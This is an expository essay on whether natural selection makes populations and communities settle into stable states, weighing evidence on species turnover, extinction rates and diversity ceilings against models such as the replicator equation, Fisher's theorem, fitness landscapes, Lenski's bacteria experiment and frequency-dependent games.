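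The choice of places is another weakness. Andrew Gonzalez and colleagues (2016) argued that the data in Dornelas's study and a similar one came disproportionately from certain regions, and that many series were short or began after people had already altered the habitat. Their argument mainly concerns whether the average community is losing species. It is a weaker objection to the finding that species lists change, which recurs across many kinds of community, but it makes the exact rate of change uncertain.

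The newest studies disagree about what drives the turnover. Malin Pinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Warming and cooling catalyse widespread temporal turnover in biodiversity*, found across 42,255 series that turnover was faster where the temperature was changing faster in either direction. Some communities may therefore be following a target that moves. Emmanuel Nwankwo and Axel Rossberg (2026), in *Widespread slowdown in short-term species turnover despite accelerating climate change*, found that turnover over periods of one to five years had slowed by about a third since the 1970s. They attribute much of ordinary turnover to interactions among species, which can keep replacing one another even in a constant environment. If they are right, many communities would never reach a fixed list of species, even in a constant climate.

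### Van Valen's constant risk of extinction

Surveys of living communities cover decades, while the proposal concerns evolution over millions of years. If communities slowly settled into lasting sets of species, we might expect their species to become less likely to go extinct. Leigh Van Valen (1973), in *A New Evolutionary Law*, examined more than 20,000 fossil groups, mostly genera and families, and found no sign that old groups were less likely to go extinct than young ones.

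Van Valen plotted the number of groups that survived to each age on a logarithmic scale. If the risk of extinction is a constant λ per million years, the share surviving to age *t* is e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>, and its logarithm falls along a straight line. At λ = 0.07, half the groups would survive for 10 million years and a quarter for 20 million. Van Valen's curves were close to straight for many kinds of organism, though the slopes differed. He concluded that a group's past survival does not lower its risk of extinction. He explained this with the Red Queen's hypothesis, his name for the idea that each species' conditions keep worsening because other species continue to evolve.

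Later work does not support a constant risk of extinction as a general law. In *The Red Queen revisited*, Seth Finnegan, Jonathan Payne and Steve Wang (2008) used a much larger database of marine fossils and found that young genera were more likely to die out than old ones in most periods. This is partly because older genera usually contain more species and live over wider areas, but a difference remained after the researchers allowed for both. Among the older genera, the risk did not vary with age.

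A genus can outlive all its original species, so species are a better test. Oskar Hagen and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Age-Dependent Extinction*, built a statistical model that accounts for species that left no fossils and applied it to 40 million years of land carnivores. Extinction risk was highest for young species and declined with age. A similar analysis using the family tree of living carnivores gave the opposite result, so the result depends heavily on the method.

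A declining risk of extinction has a simpler explanation than species settling in. James Saulsbury and colleagues (2024), in *Age-dependent extinction and the neutral theory of biodiversity*, fitted a model in which every individual has the same prospects whatever its species, so no species is better adapted than another. New species start out rare, and rare species often die out by bad luck, like the small colonies of cells discussed earlier. Those that survive have usually become common, so they last longer. The model closely matched the lifespans of Paleozoic zooplankton species.

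Whether a species' risk of extinction depends on its age is a separate question from whether extinction has become rarer overall. David Raup and Jack Sepkoski (1982), in *Mass Extinctions in the Marine Fossil Record*, found that the background rate of extinction among marine families had fallen from about 4.6 families per million years in the early Cambrian to about 2.0 in recent times. This is one of the few long-term trends toward the stability that the proposal requires. In *Volatility and the Phanerozoic decline of background extinction intensity*, Norman Gilinsky (1994) attributed the decline to the loss of groups with high turnover, which left the slower groups behind. On his account, this sorting among large groups made the biosphere steadier. But families still go extinct, so the set of species is not permanent.

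### Whether diversity has a ceiling

The number of species could still stay steady over millions of years if diversity had a ceiling. In the simplest model, the number of species *S* changes at the rate *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*), where *r* is the growth rate when there are few species and *K* is the ceiling. Below *K*, new species form faster than old ones die out, and above *K*, they form more slowly. The count therefore returns to *K* after a disturbance, even if every species is eventually replaced. This steady count is an attractor of the kind Flint describes.

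In *Species Richness at Continental Scales Is Dominated by Ecological Limits*, Daniel Rabosky and Allen Hurlbert (2015) argued that ecological limits largely determine how many species a continent holds. Their reasons were that regions with more area, warmth and plant growth have more species, that the number of species has been largely steady over long stretches of the fossil record, and that diversity responds predictably to mass extinctions and major evolutionary innovations. They gave little weight to a popular line of evidence, the slowing of branching in family trees of living species, because they considered such trees a weak test. The limit they proposed can move when resources change.

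In a reply published alongside, *Species Diversity Is Dynamic and Unbounded at Local and Continental Scales*, Luke Harmon and Susan Harrison (2015) argued that communities are nearly always open to new species and far from any limit. They considered the fossil and geographical evidence weak and inconsistent, and relied more on invasions and on experiments in which researchers add species. In New Zealand, for example, Dov Sax and Steven Gaines (2008) counted about 2,000 native plant species and about as many introduced ones growing wild, with only three native plants extinct. The flora was therefore open to invasion once ships began to bring seeds from elsewhere. Some native species may still be dying out slowly, so the final count could be lower.

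The disagreement is partly about timescales. A community can take in new species for centuries and still have a limit on its number of species that takes a million years to have an effect, so invasions alone cannot show whether a limit exists. Two large fossil studies since then cover the longer period, and their results differ between land and sea.

In *Diversity dynamics of Phanerozoic terrestrial tetrapods at the local-community scale*, Roger Close and colleagues (2019) used more than 145,000 fossil records to estimate how many species of four-limbed vertebrates lived together in one place on land. They report that the local number of non-flying species has at most tripled in 300 million years. Most of the growth came in two bursts, one after vertebrates colonized the land and one around the extinction of the large dinosaurs. The local number of mammal species tripled in the second burst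 and did not rise again over the next 66 million years.

*Post-extinction recovery of the Phanerozoic oceans and biodiversity hotspots* (Pedro Cermeño and colleagues, 2022) modelled the growth of marine invertebrate diversity region by region. The model that best matched the fossil record included ceilings on diversity, but less than 2% of the shallow sea floor ever came close to them. Elsewhere, diversity kept growing nearly as fast as it would without a limit until a mass extinction set it back. The ratio of diversity to the ceiling would measure how far the sea is from the target, though the ceiling is a model estimate that nobody has observed directly.

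The record therefore best supports a steady number of species, mainly among land vertebrates in one place. This falls short of the proposal, which requires both the number and types of living things to stay stable. The record also does not establish whether selection is the cause.

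## When fitness is fixed: does selection drive a population to a resting point?

The fossil record leaves open whether selection brings life to a resting point, but in the simplest models of selection, the population does reach one. These models assume that each heritable type multiplies at its own fixed rate, regardless of the other types. Fixed fitness is therefore the best case for the proposal. Sex and new mutations both complicate the result.

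### The replicator equation

Suppose that a population reproduces without sex and contains several types. Type *i* has *N<sub>i</sub>* members, and their number grows at a fixed rate *r<sub>i</sub>*, so d*N<sub>i</sub>*/d*t* = *r<sub>i</sub>N<sub>i</sub>*. The type's share of the population, *x<sub>i</sub>*, is *N<sub>i</sub>* divided by the total. The total grows at the average rate *r̄*, which is the sum of every type's rate multiplied by its share. A type's share rises if the type multiplies faster than average and falls if it multiplies more slowly:

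d*x<sub>i</sub>*/d*t* = *x<sub>i</sub>*(*r<sub>i</sub>* − *r̄*)

Under the replicator equation, if a type makes up 20% of the population and grows by 5% a day while the average is 3%, its share rises by 0.2 × 2%, or 0.4 percentage points, a day. Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2026), in *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics*, derive a general version in which growth rates can depend on the mix of types, and treat fixed rates as the simplest case.

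When growth rates are fixed, the fittest type takes over. The ratio of any other type's share to the fittest type's share shrinks exponentially, at the difference between their growth rates. If the fittest type grows by 5% a day and a rival by 4%, that ratio halves about every 69 days.

Mean fitness rises as selection proceeds. Its rate of change is the sum of *r<sub>i</sub>* × d*x<sub>i</sub>*/d*t* over all types, which equals the mean of the squared fitnesses minus the square of the mean fitness. This difference is the variance in fitness, which is never negative and is zero only if every type still present has the same fitness.

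For organisms that breed in separate generations, mean fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. If two types have fitness 1.1 and 1.0, and the fitter type makes up 10% of the population, mean fitness is 0.1 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.0100 and the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1<sup>2</sup> = 0.0009. Mean fitness therefore rises by about 0.0009, to 1.0109. Counting the offspring gives the same answer, since the fitter type's share becomes 0.11/1.01, or 10.9%, which makes mean fitness 1.0109. The rise is fastest when the two types are equally common, and the fitter type passes 99% of the population after 72 generations.

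Mean fitness is therefore a Lyapunov function for this model, a quantity that only rises as the system runs. It measures progress towards the resting point, as remaining energy does for the rolling ball.

The model passes all four tests from the start of the inquiry. The target is a population made up entirely of the fittest type, and the basin is every mixture that contains any of that type. If a disaster cut the better type in the example back to 1%, it would pass 99% again after 97 generations. If the disaster killed all of the fittest type, the population would leave the basin and settle on the next best type instead. If all the types were equally fit, their shares would not change.

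So far, only the proportions of the types settle, not the size of the population. A population growing continuously at 5% a day would multiply about 84 million times in a year, so a model with fixed growth rates cannot have steady numbers unless the winning type's rate is zero. Crowding can stop this growth. Suppose it lowers every type's growth rate by the same amount, *cN*, where *N* is the total population. The average rate also falls by *cN*, so the differences in the replicator equation stay the same and the same type wins. The total levels off where *cN* equals the winner's uncrowded growth rate. Both the proportions and the total then settle, as the proposal requires, provided that crowding affects every type equally.

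### Fisher's theorem and the Price equation

Ronald Fisher (1930), in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*, claimed something similar for living things in general and called it the fundamental theorem of natural selection. According to the theorem, the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. Fisher used "genetic variance" to mean the part of the variation that a biologist could predict by adding up the average effects of each individual's gene variants. In an asexual population, where offspring are copies of their parents, this part is all of the heritable variation.

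Biologists long took Fisher's fundamental theorem to mean that a population's mean fitness always increases. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, describes how they accepted the idea uncritically, then rejected it decades later when simple models showed that mean fitness can fall. In the 1970s, George Price showed that the theorem holds if it is read more narrowly. LaGatta (2022), in *The Mathematics of Evolution*, quotes Price's explanation that everyone had supposed Fisher to be talking about the total change in fitness, when he meant only the part due to natural selection.

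The equation that bears Price's name separates that part from the rest. Let *z* be any measurable trait and *w* an individual's relative fitness, scaled so that its average is 1. The change in the trait's average from parents to offspring is then

Δ*z̄* = cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

The covariance term is the effect of selection, and it is positive if parents with high values of the trait leave more offspring than average. In the last term, Δ*z* is the difference between a parent and the average of its offspring, and E means the average over all parents. This term includes every change between parents and their offspring. The equation follows from arithmetic alone, because the offspring average is the average of *w*(*z* + Δ*z*) over the parents, and subtracting the parents' average leaves the two terms.

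Fisher's theorem is the case where the trait is fitness itself. If colder weather lowers the fitness of both types in the earlier example, 1.1 and 1.0, by 0.02 in the next generation, the selection term is still about 0.0009, the variance divided by the mean. The other term is −0.02. Mean fitness therefore falls from 1.0100 to 0.9909, even though selection raises it by exactly the amount given by the theorem.

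Fisher called such losses the "deterioration of the environment" and left them out of the theorem. They include losses that a population causes itself. In Gardner's example, selfish individuals do better than their neighbours, but as selfishness spreads, everyone has more selfish neighbours and mean fitness drops.

Read this way, the theorem is correct but does not provide a Lyapunov function, because the other term can lower mean fitness by more than selection raises it. To show that a population settles, one would also need to know how that term behaves, and the Price equation holds however it behaves. LaGatta reports that Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield criticized the equation as a mere tautology, while Steven Frank considered its generality a strength. The criticism is fair for the question of whether life comes to rest, because an identity that holds for every population cannot show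 which ones settle.

### Landscapes with several peaks

The geneticist Sewall Wright (1932) pictured selection as a climb across a landscape in which height stands for fitness. Biologists use the picture in two ways. In one, each point is a genotype (an individual's combination of gene variants), and the height is that genotype's fitness. In the other, each point is a whole population with a certain mix of variants, and the height is its mean fitness.

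For three types that reproduce asexually, the second kind of landscape is a tilted flat triangle. Each corner is a population of only one type, and selection takes the population to the highest corner. Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2017), in *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems*, point out that it does not take the steepest path there. A rare type has few members to reproduce, so its share can rise only slowly however fit it is. The path is steepest only if distance is measured so that a change of one percentage point is a longer step for a rare type than for a common one.

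The several peaks that Wright had in mind appear even with fixed fitnesses when organisms carry two copies of a gene. Suppose that individuals with two copies of variant A have fitness 1.0, those with two copies of B have 0.9, and those with one of each have 0.8. Variant A does well where it is common, because it is then usually paired with another A. A randomly mating population that starts with more than a third of its copies A ends up all A, with a mean fitness of 1.0. One that starts below a third ends up all B and stays at 0.9. Mean fitness is only 0.867 when exactly a third of the copies are A, so it would have to fall before a population on the lower peak could reach the higher one.

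A landscape with many peaks still meets Flint's definition, since the target set can contain all of them. It becomes a weak case only if nearly every state is a peak. Stuart Kauffman and Simon Levin (1987), in *Towards a general theory of adaptive walks on rugged landscapes*, studied an extreme version in which each genotype's fitness is random and independent of its neighbours'. With 10 genes of two variants each, a genotype has 10 neighbours that differ from it in one gene. It is a peak if it is fitter than all of them, which has a 1 in 11 chance. About 93 of the 1,024 genotypes are therefore peaks, and reaching one narrows the possibilities by about 3.5 bits.

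Real landscapes can be smoother than that. Andrei Papkou and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, edited one gene in the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and measured the fitness of more than 260,000 versions with an antibiotic present. They found 514 peaks, so reaching one narrows the possibilities by about 9 bits. Many uphill paths led to the highest peaks, but the basins of different peaks overlapped heavily, and which peak a population would climb often depended on chance. For a single gene in a single environment, this comes close to meeting the proposal's requirements of a small target, a very large basin and many valleys.

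Populations can also cross from one peak to another by chance. Ao (2004), in *Mathematical Structure of Evolutionary Theory*, offers a speculative model in which a population without random fluctuations reaches a peak determined by its starting point and stays there forever. With fluctuations, it can cross a valley to another peak, at a rate that falls exponentially with the valley's depth. If one valley reduces the rate by a factor of about 150, a valley twice as deep reduces it by a factor of about 22,000. Such a population can stay at a peak for a long time, but it has no permanent resting point.

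### What sex does to the climb

In a population without sex, the fittest genotype can take over because its offspring have the same genotype. In sexual reproduction, each parent passes on half its gene copies, so a successful combination may not survive into the next generation.

The simplest case is a gene whose best genotype is the heterozygote, an individual with two different variants of the gene, A and B. Suppose that AA has fitness 0.9, AB has 1 and BB has 0.8. A population of only AB individuals would have a mean fitness of 1, but a quarter of its offspring would be AA and a quarter BB, so the mean fitness of all the offspring would be 0.925. Selection then changes the proportions until two thirds of the gene copies are A, where both variants do equally well. Newborns are then 44% AA, 44% AB and 11% BB, and mean fitness settles at about 0.933.

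This population does come to rest. AB has the same fitness whether A came from the mother or the father, so the table of fitnesses is symmetric. Bratus and colleagues note that mean fitness is then a Lyapunov function, meaning that it rises until the population comes to rest. The population reaches the highest mean fitness that any mix of variants produced by random mating can have. This is lower than the fitness of the best genotype.

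A new mutation could still disrupt this resting point. Van Cleve (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, considers a third variant, here called C, that gives every carrier the heterozygote's fitness whatever the other copy is. While C is rare, its carriers have a fitness of 1 in a population that averages 0.933, so it spreads by about 7% a generation and eventually replaces both A and B. Population geneticists call the old resting point internally stable, because it is stable among the existing variants, but not externally stable. Of the possible targets, the population had reached steady numbers but not uninvadability.

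With two or more genes, mean fitness can fall from one generation to the next, so it can fail to be a Lyapunov function. Suppose organisms carry one copy of each gene, as many algae do, and two of the genes work well only in matched pairs. The pairs AB and ab have fitness 1.1, and the mismatched pairs Ab and aB have fitness 0.9. The population starts as half AB and half ab, so its mean fitness is 1.10. Half of all matings are between an AB and an ab. If the genes recombine freely, so that each offspring draws each gene independently from either parent, half the young from those matings are mismatched. A quarter of the next generation therefore has fitness 0.9, and mean fitness drops to 0.75 × 1.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 1.05.

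Selection could not have prevented the first drop, because all the parents had the same fitness. In the Price equation, the whole loss appears in the term for differences between parents and offspring. Mean fitness then kept falling to about 1.01, where selection removed mismatched pairs as fast as recombination made them.

If the pairs started out equally common, mean fitness stays at 1.01. If AB had a slight lead, say 51% to 49%, then A occurs with B more often than b occurs with a, and the lead grows. Within about a hundred generations, nearly everyone is AB and mean fitness is back at 1.10. This population reaches a resting point even though its mean fitness fell at first.

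P. A. P. Moran's *On the nonexistence of adaptive topographies* (1964) proved that this problem is general. With two genes and fixed fitnesses, mean fitness can decrease from one generation to the next, and a population's resting points need not be peaks of mean fitness. Warren Ewens (1969) showed that the old picture still holds when the effects of different genes add up. They do not add up in the matched-pairs example, because A is an advantage with B and a handicap with b.

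Without a Lyapunov function, a population might never come to rest. In *Stable cycling in discrete-time genetic models*, Alan Hastings (1981) found examples with two genes and fixed fitnesses in which the proportions of the gene combinations rise and fall forever. Ethan Akin (1982) proved in *Cycling in simple genetic systems* that the same can happen when reproduction is continuous. These cycles occur even though the environment is constant and no type's fitness depends on how common the others are. The cycle is an attractor, so it still meets Flint's definition if the modeller accepts a repeating sequence as a target, but not if the target must be a fixed mix of types.

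The cycles seem to need unusual conditions. Thomas Nagylaki, Josef Hofbauer and Pavol Brunovský (1999) proved in *Convergence of multilocus systems under weak epistasis or weak selection* that, apart from exceptional cases, populations with fixed fitnesses settle at an equilibrium if fitness differences are small compared with the rate of recombination. This happens because recombination quickly brings the gene combinations close to the proportions expected by chance, and mean fitness rises during the slow changes that follow.

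### Lenski's long-term experiment with bacteria

All these results assume a fixed list of types. Richard Lenski's experiment with *E. coli* shows what happens when mutation keeps adding to the list. The experiment is otherwise close to the best case for reaching a resting point, because the bacteria reproduce without sex and the researchers repeat the same conditions every day.

Lenski started the experiment in February 1988 with 12 populations descended from a single strain. Each lives in a flask with 10 millilitres of liquid containing a little glucose. Every day, a researcher moves 1% of the liquid to a flask of fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply about a hundredfold until the glucose runs out. This takes about 6.64 doublings, or generations. The team freezes samples every 500 generations and can revive them later. To measure fitness, researchers mix evolved cells with the ancestor,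 let them compete, and tell them apart by the colour of their colonies. A relative fitness of 1.5 means that the evolved cells double one and a half times for each doubling of the ancestor.

Fitness rose in all 12 populations, quickly at first and then more slowly. After 10,000 generations, the data fitted a hyperbola, a curve that levels off at a ceiling. Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, extended the measurements to 50,000 generations and found that a power law fitted better:

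*w* = (1 + *bt*)<sup>*a*</sup>

Here *w* is fitness relative to the ancestor and *t* is the number of generations. With the fitted values, *a* = 0.095 and *b* = 0.00515, the curve gives a fitness of about 1.26 after 2,000 generations, 1.46 after 10,000 and 1.70 after 50,000. The curve has no upper limit, and once *bt* is large, each doubling of the elapsed time multiplies fitness by 2<sup>0.095</sup>, a gain of about 7%. A power law fitted only to the first 20,000 generations predicted fitness over the next 30,000 well, whereas the hyperbola predicted too little improvement. Lenski and colleagues published measurements up to 60,000 generations in 2015, and these still followed the power law.

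This evidence cannot rule out a distant upper limit on fitness. The curve predicts a fitness of about 4.7 after 2.5 billion generations, and some physical limit must exist, because a cell needs time to copy its DNA and build a second cell. But the experiment does show that these populations were still improving after tens of thousands of generations in the same conditions.

One population also evolved to eat citrate, which is in the liquid but which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski, 2008) reports that cells able to eat it had appeared by generation 31,500, and that the population then grew several times larger. To find out whether a single rare mutation was responsible, the team revived frozen cells from different times and let them evolve again. The ancestor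 produced no citrate eaters among 8.4 trillion cells, but samples of that population from about generation 20,000 on produced them repeatedly. An earlier mutation had evidently made the change more likely. Blount and colleagues (2012) traced the change itself to a duplicated stretch of DNA, which put the gene for a citrate transporter next to a switch that is on when oxygen is present.

How rare the innovation is depends on the conditions. Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich (2016) selected directly for growth on citrate and obtained 46 independent mutants, some within 12 generations. In Lenski's flasks, though, an observer at generation 30,000 would have seen a steady population size and fitness gains that had become small, and could easily have concluded that the population was near its resting point.

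The experiment moved to Jeffrey Barrick's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin in 2022 and passed 80,000 generations in 2024. At the usual pace, it would reach about 85,000 in 2026. None of the other 11 populations is known to have evolved the ability to live on citrate.

### Improvement without a target

If fitness can rise without limit, the bacteria evolve in a clear direction but have no final state that Flint could call the target. He noticed this problem in *The ground of optimization*, where the target for a person trying to make money is a high bank balance, which he remarks has no upper bound. One of his readers raised the problem as an objection, citing someone who wants to travel as fast as possible and will try to go faster whatever speed they reach.

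The usual fix is to replace the target set with a ranking of states. In Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, which includes biological evolution among its examples, a system optimizes if its state moves up the ranking over time. The ranking has to cover any two states, though it can allow ties, and if one state ranks above a second and the second above a third, the first must rank above the third. For the flasks, one could rank populations by their fitness relative to the ancestor. The bacteria that were one step away from eating citrate at generation 20,000 would rank no higher for that, because Altair judges a state only by its own position, not by what it may lead to.

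A ranking does not need a top. *Draft inferring minimizers* illustrates this with the integers, which go on forever in both directions in their ordinary order but end at zero when ranked by distance from zero. A target set is like the ranking by distance, while the power law for fitness is like the ordinary order, at least over any period that researchers can observe.

The two approaches are closely related, because a ranking amounts to a series of target sets, one inside another. The average population reached the target "fitness of at least 1.3" within a few thousand generations, and later reached the smaller target "fitness of at least 1.6". A modeller can apply Flint's definition to each target separately, but with a ranking, they don't have to say which target is the last.

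Using only a ranking also loses information. *Order-theoretic optimization* observes that an order alone can show whether a system is going up, but not whether it is optimizing more strongly than another. On the fitted curve, the bacteria's rise in fitness from 1.00 to 1.26 takes 2,000 generations and a rise of the same size from 1.46 takes nearly 50,000, but a ranking records each only as a move upwards. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* calls the approach quite limiting for similar reasons. That essay discusses an alternative, Altair's measure in bits, which is based on Yudkowsky's. This measure needs baseline probabilities, however, and there is no agreed set for bacterial genomes.

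The modeller has to choose the ranking in advance, as with a target. Mean fitness is a reasonable choice for bacteria without sex. It works less well for the matched pairs of genes, where mean fitness fell from 1.10 to 1.01 on the way to a resting point. Steady improvement is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for a population to settle.

The repair lets a defender say that the bacteria are optimizing, but the original proposal is that the types and numbers of living things become stable. A defender could instead rank populations by how steady they are, and the evidence from the flasks would then be mixed. On the fitted curve, fitness was rising about 150 times more slowly at generation 50,000 than at the start, so by that measure the populations had become much steadier. But Benjamin Good and colleagues (2017) sequenced samples from all 12 populations for *The dynamics of molecular evolution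 over 60,000 generations* and found beneficial mutations still competing and spreading throughout the experiment.

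## When each type's fitness depends on the others

A tree that grows taller than its neighbours gets more light and shades them. Once all the trees are tall, none gets more light than before, and each has grown wood with energy that could have gone into seeds. Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004), in *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*, credit J. B. S. Haldane with pointing out in 1932 that this kind of selection could drive a species extinct.

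Fixed-fitness models don't describe the trees, because a tree's success depends on the trees around it. Biologists call selection frequency-dependent when a type's fitness changes with how common the various types are. The heights on Wright's landscape then change as the population evolves.

### Selection that lowers mean fitness

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory, is an extreme case of this. Suppose individuals meet in random pairs and their payoffs are their growth rates. Two cooperators get 3 each, and two defectors get 1 each. If a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 5. When defectors make up 10% of the population, a defector earns 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 on average and a cooperator earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so defectors spread.

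Defectors are fitter than cooperators at every frequency, by 2 − *d* when their share of the population is *d*. Mean fitness is 3 − *d* − *d*<sup>2</sup>, so it keeps falling, from 3 to 1, as defectors take over.

Fisher's theorem still holds in its narrow sense. At 10% defectors, the variance in fitness is 0.1 × 0.9 × 1.9<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.325, and selection alone would raise mean fitness at that rate. But each additional defector lowers everyone's average payoff, which reduces mean fitness at a rate of 0.530. Mean fitness therefore falls by about 0.205 per unit of time. Dieckmann and Ferrière note that Fisher does not seem to have had such effects in mind when he wrote of a deteriorating environment.

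Any mixture with some defectors nevertheless ends up all defectors, and does so again after a disturbance. The population therefore meets Flint's definition of an optimizing system, with a target state that has the lowest mean fitness of any mixture. The share of defectors is a Lyapunov function here because it only rises.

Mean fitness would still be a Lyapunov function if the payoffs were symmetric, meaning that two individuals who meet always receive the same amount, as in the heterozygote example. In *Fitness Optimization and Evolution of Permanent Replicator Systems*, Drozhzhin, Yakushkina and Bratus (2019) say that the broad reading of Fisher's theorem holds only in such cases, which they consider exceptional. The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are not symmetric, because when a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 5.

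### Evolutionarily stable states

In other games, neither type takes over. Suppose pairs of animals compete for food worth 2 units. Hawks fight for it, while doves share it with each other and give way to hawks. Two hawks average −1 each because of injuries, a hawk that meets a dove gets 2 and leaves the dove with 0, and two doves get 1 each. Hawks do better than doves when hawks are less than half the population and worse when they are more than half, so the population settles at half and half.

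Mean fitness does not predict how this population will evolve. It falls from 0.98 to 0.5 if the population starts with 10% hawks, but rises from −0.62 to 0.5 if it starts with 90%. A population of only doves would have a mean fitness of 1, but hawks would invade it.

Half and half is an evolutionarily stable state. Harper and Safyan (2020), in *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics*, define this as a mixture that would earn more than any nearby mixture under the conditions that the nearby mixture creates. If *x̂<sub>i</sub>* is type *i*'s share in the stable state, *x<sub>i</sub>* its present share and *f<sub>i</sub>* its present fitness, the condition is

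Σ *x̂<sub>i</sub>f<sub>i</sub>* > Σ *x<sub>i</sub>f<sub>i</sub>*

Such a state attracts nearby populations, and its Lyapunov function is the relative entropy, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *x̂<sub>i</sub>* ln(*x̂<sub>i</sub>*/*x<sub>i</sub>*)

*D* is zero at the stable state and positive everywhere else. The replicator equation implies that the logarithm of each type's share changes at the rate *f<sub>i</sub>* − *f̄*, where *f̄* is the mean fitness. *D* therefore changes at the rate −(Σ *x̂<sub>i</sub>f<sub>i</sub>* − *f̄*), which is negative by the definition of the stable state. For hawks and doves, *D* is 0.51 at 10% hawks, 0.09 at 30% and 0 at 50%.

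*D* serves the same purpose as mean fitness in the fixed-fitness model, but it measures distance from the stable state, so a modeller has to know that state before calculating *D*. A biologist studying an unfamiliar community could not use it to find out which state the community was approaching.

The stable state also differs from a fitness peak. In *Evolutionary Optimisation Models and Matrix Games* (2001), Meszéna, Kisdi and colleagues describe how the landscape becomes flat when the population reaches a mixed stable state, because all the types in the mixture are then equally fit. They cite field evidence for peaks in some species and for equal fitness in others. One example of equal fitness comes from Mart Gross's 1985 study of coho salmon, in which large males fight for females and small males sneak in to mate.

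### Populations that go round in circles

In rock-paper-scissors, each type beats one of the others and loses to the third. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The three types are equally fit when each makes up a third of the population, but selection doesn't move the population towards that mixture. Wins and losses always cancel, so mean fitness is zero whatever the shares. The equal mixture would also average zero against any population. *D* therefore never changes, and a population that starts with 60% of one type and 20% of each of the others cycles forever, with each type's share swinging between about 13% and 60%.

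If a disease shifts the types' shares, the population follows a new closed path and never returns to the old one. Like the satellite, the game therefore fails the test of recovery from a perturbation, at least if the target is a particular cycle or the central mixture.

Small changes to the rules remove the endless circling. If a win is worth 2 and a loss still costs 1, the population spirals in to equal shares. If a loss costs more than a win brings, it spirals outwards, and one type after another becomes very rare. Harper and Safyan found that adding a simple memory of earlier generations' selection can also make the population spiral inwards or outwards.

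Dieckmann and Ferrière describe work by Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively (1996) on a similar game among male side-blotched lizards. Some males defend territories, some guard their mates and some sneak matings. Territorial males do best where most males guard mates, guards do best among sneakers, and sneakers do best among territorial males. Which type spreads depends on which is common, so it can't be predicted by ranking the three from worst to best.

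A cycle can also be an attractor. Drozhzhin and colleagues discuss the hypercycle, a ring of types in which each type helps the next to reproduce. In rings of two to four types, each type settles at a fixed share of the population. With five or more, the shares approach one cycle and return to it after a disturbance. Such a population would meet a target of permanence, which allows endless swings between fixed limits, but not a target of steady numbers.

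### When selection maximizes something

One can work out these games one at a time, but *When Does Evolution Optimize?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 1996) gives a general answer to when selection maximizes anything.

They start from a type's long-run growth rate, *ρ*(*X*, *E*), which depends on its traits *X* and its environment *E*. The environment includes everything that affects an individual from outside, such as food, crowding and the types of its neighbours. An established population of type *X* creates its own environment, *E<sub>X</sub>*, in which its long-run growth rate is zero, since otherwise it would still be growing or shrinking. A rare mutant *Y* can spread if its invasion fitness, which is its long-run growth rate *ρ*(*Y*, *E<sub>X</sub>*) in that environment, is positive.

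Metz and colleagues define an optimization principle as a function *ψ*(*X*) that selection maximizes whatever constraints the traits are under. They proved that one exists if and only if there is also a function *φ*(*E*) such that

sign *ρ*(*X*, *E*) = sign(*ψ*(*X*) + *φ*(*E*))

for every environment that a resident population could create. In words, all of a type's traits have to act through a single number, its ability to cope, and all the features of the environment through another, its quality. A type grows if the two add up to more than zero.

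This condition is sufficient because it ensures that every successful invasion raises *ψ*. A resident's growth rate in its own environment is zero, so *φ*(*E<sub>X</sub>*) = −*ψ*(*X*). A mutant *Y* can therefore invade only if *ψ*(*Y*) is greater than *ψ*(*X*).

The condition is also necessary. Suppose that selection maximizes some *ψ* under every constraint, including one that allows only two types, *X* and *Y*. The type with the higher *ψ* must then win every such contest, so *Y* can invade *X* exactly when *ψ*(*Y*) is greater than *ψ*(*X*). Defining *φ*(*E<sub>X</sub>*) as −*ψ*(*X*) gives the equation above for every pair.

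Because *φ*(*E<sub>X</sub>*) = −*ψ*(*X*), each rise in *ψ* lowers the quality of the environment by the same amount. Selection therefore drives the environment to the worst state in which any of the available types can maintain its numbers. Metz and colleagues call this a pessimization principle, or *Verelendung*, German for impoverishment.

Competition for one resource is the simplest case. Suppose several strains of algae need phosphate. Strain A can maintain itself at 10 micrograms per litre and strain B at 6. A population of A draws the phosphate down to 10, where B still grows. As B spreads, it draws the level down to 6, and A starves. A strain that needed only 4 would replace B in the same way. The strain that can live with the least phosphate wins, even if a competitor grows twice as fast when phosphate is plentiful.

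Metz and colleagues also describe birds that need nest sites. Suppose there are 100 sites, each nesting bird raises 3 young, and half of all birds, old and young, survive the winter. Each spring, 200 birds compete for the 100 sites, and the losers leave. A mutant type that raises 4 young increases by 25% a year while it is rare, and eventually replaces the residents. Then 250 birds compete for the sites each spring, and a bird's chance of getting one falls from 50% to 40%. Each nesting bird now raises more young, but still only 100 birds nest each year.

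An optimization principle can exist even if population sizes never become steady. In another of their models, each type has a reproduction rate *a* in good times and a sensitivity *b* to bad times, and its numbers may fluctuate chaotically. Selection maximizes ln(*a*)/*b*. Types can also differ in how much each individual harms the shared environment, but this doesn't affect which type wins.

Fluctuations do prevent selection from being treated as optimization in other models. *Analysis of a functional response with prey-density dependent handling time*, a 2021 study of a predator's evolution, found that selection minimizes prey density if the populations settle and the predator turns food into offspring at a constant rate. If the populations cycle, selection becomes frequency-dependent and the analysis no longer reduces to finding an optimum.

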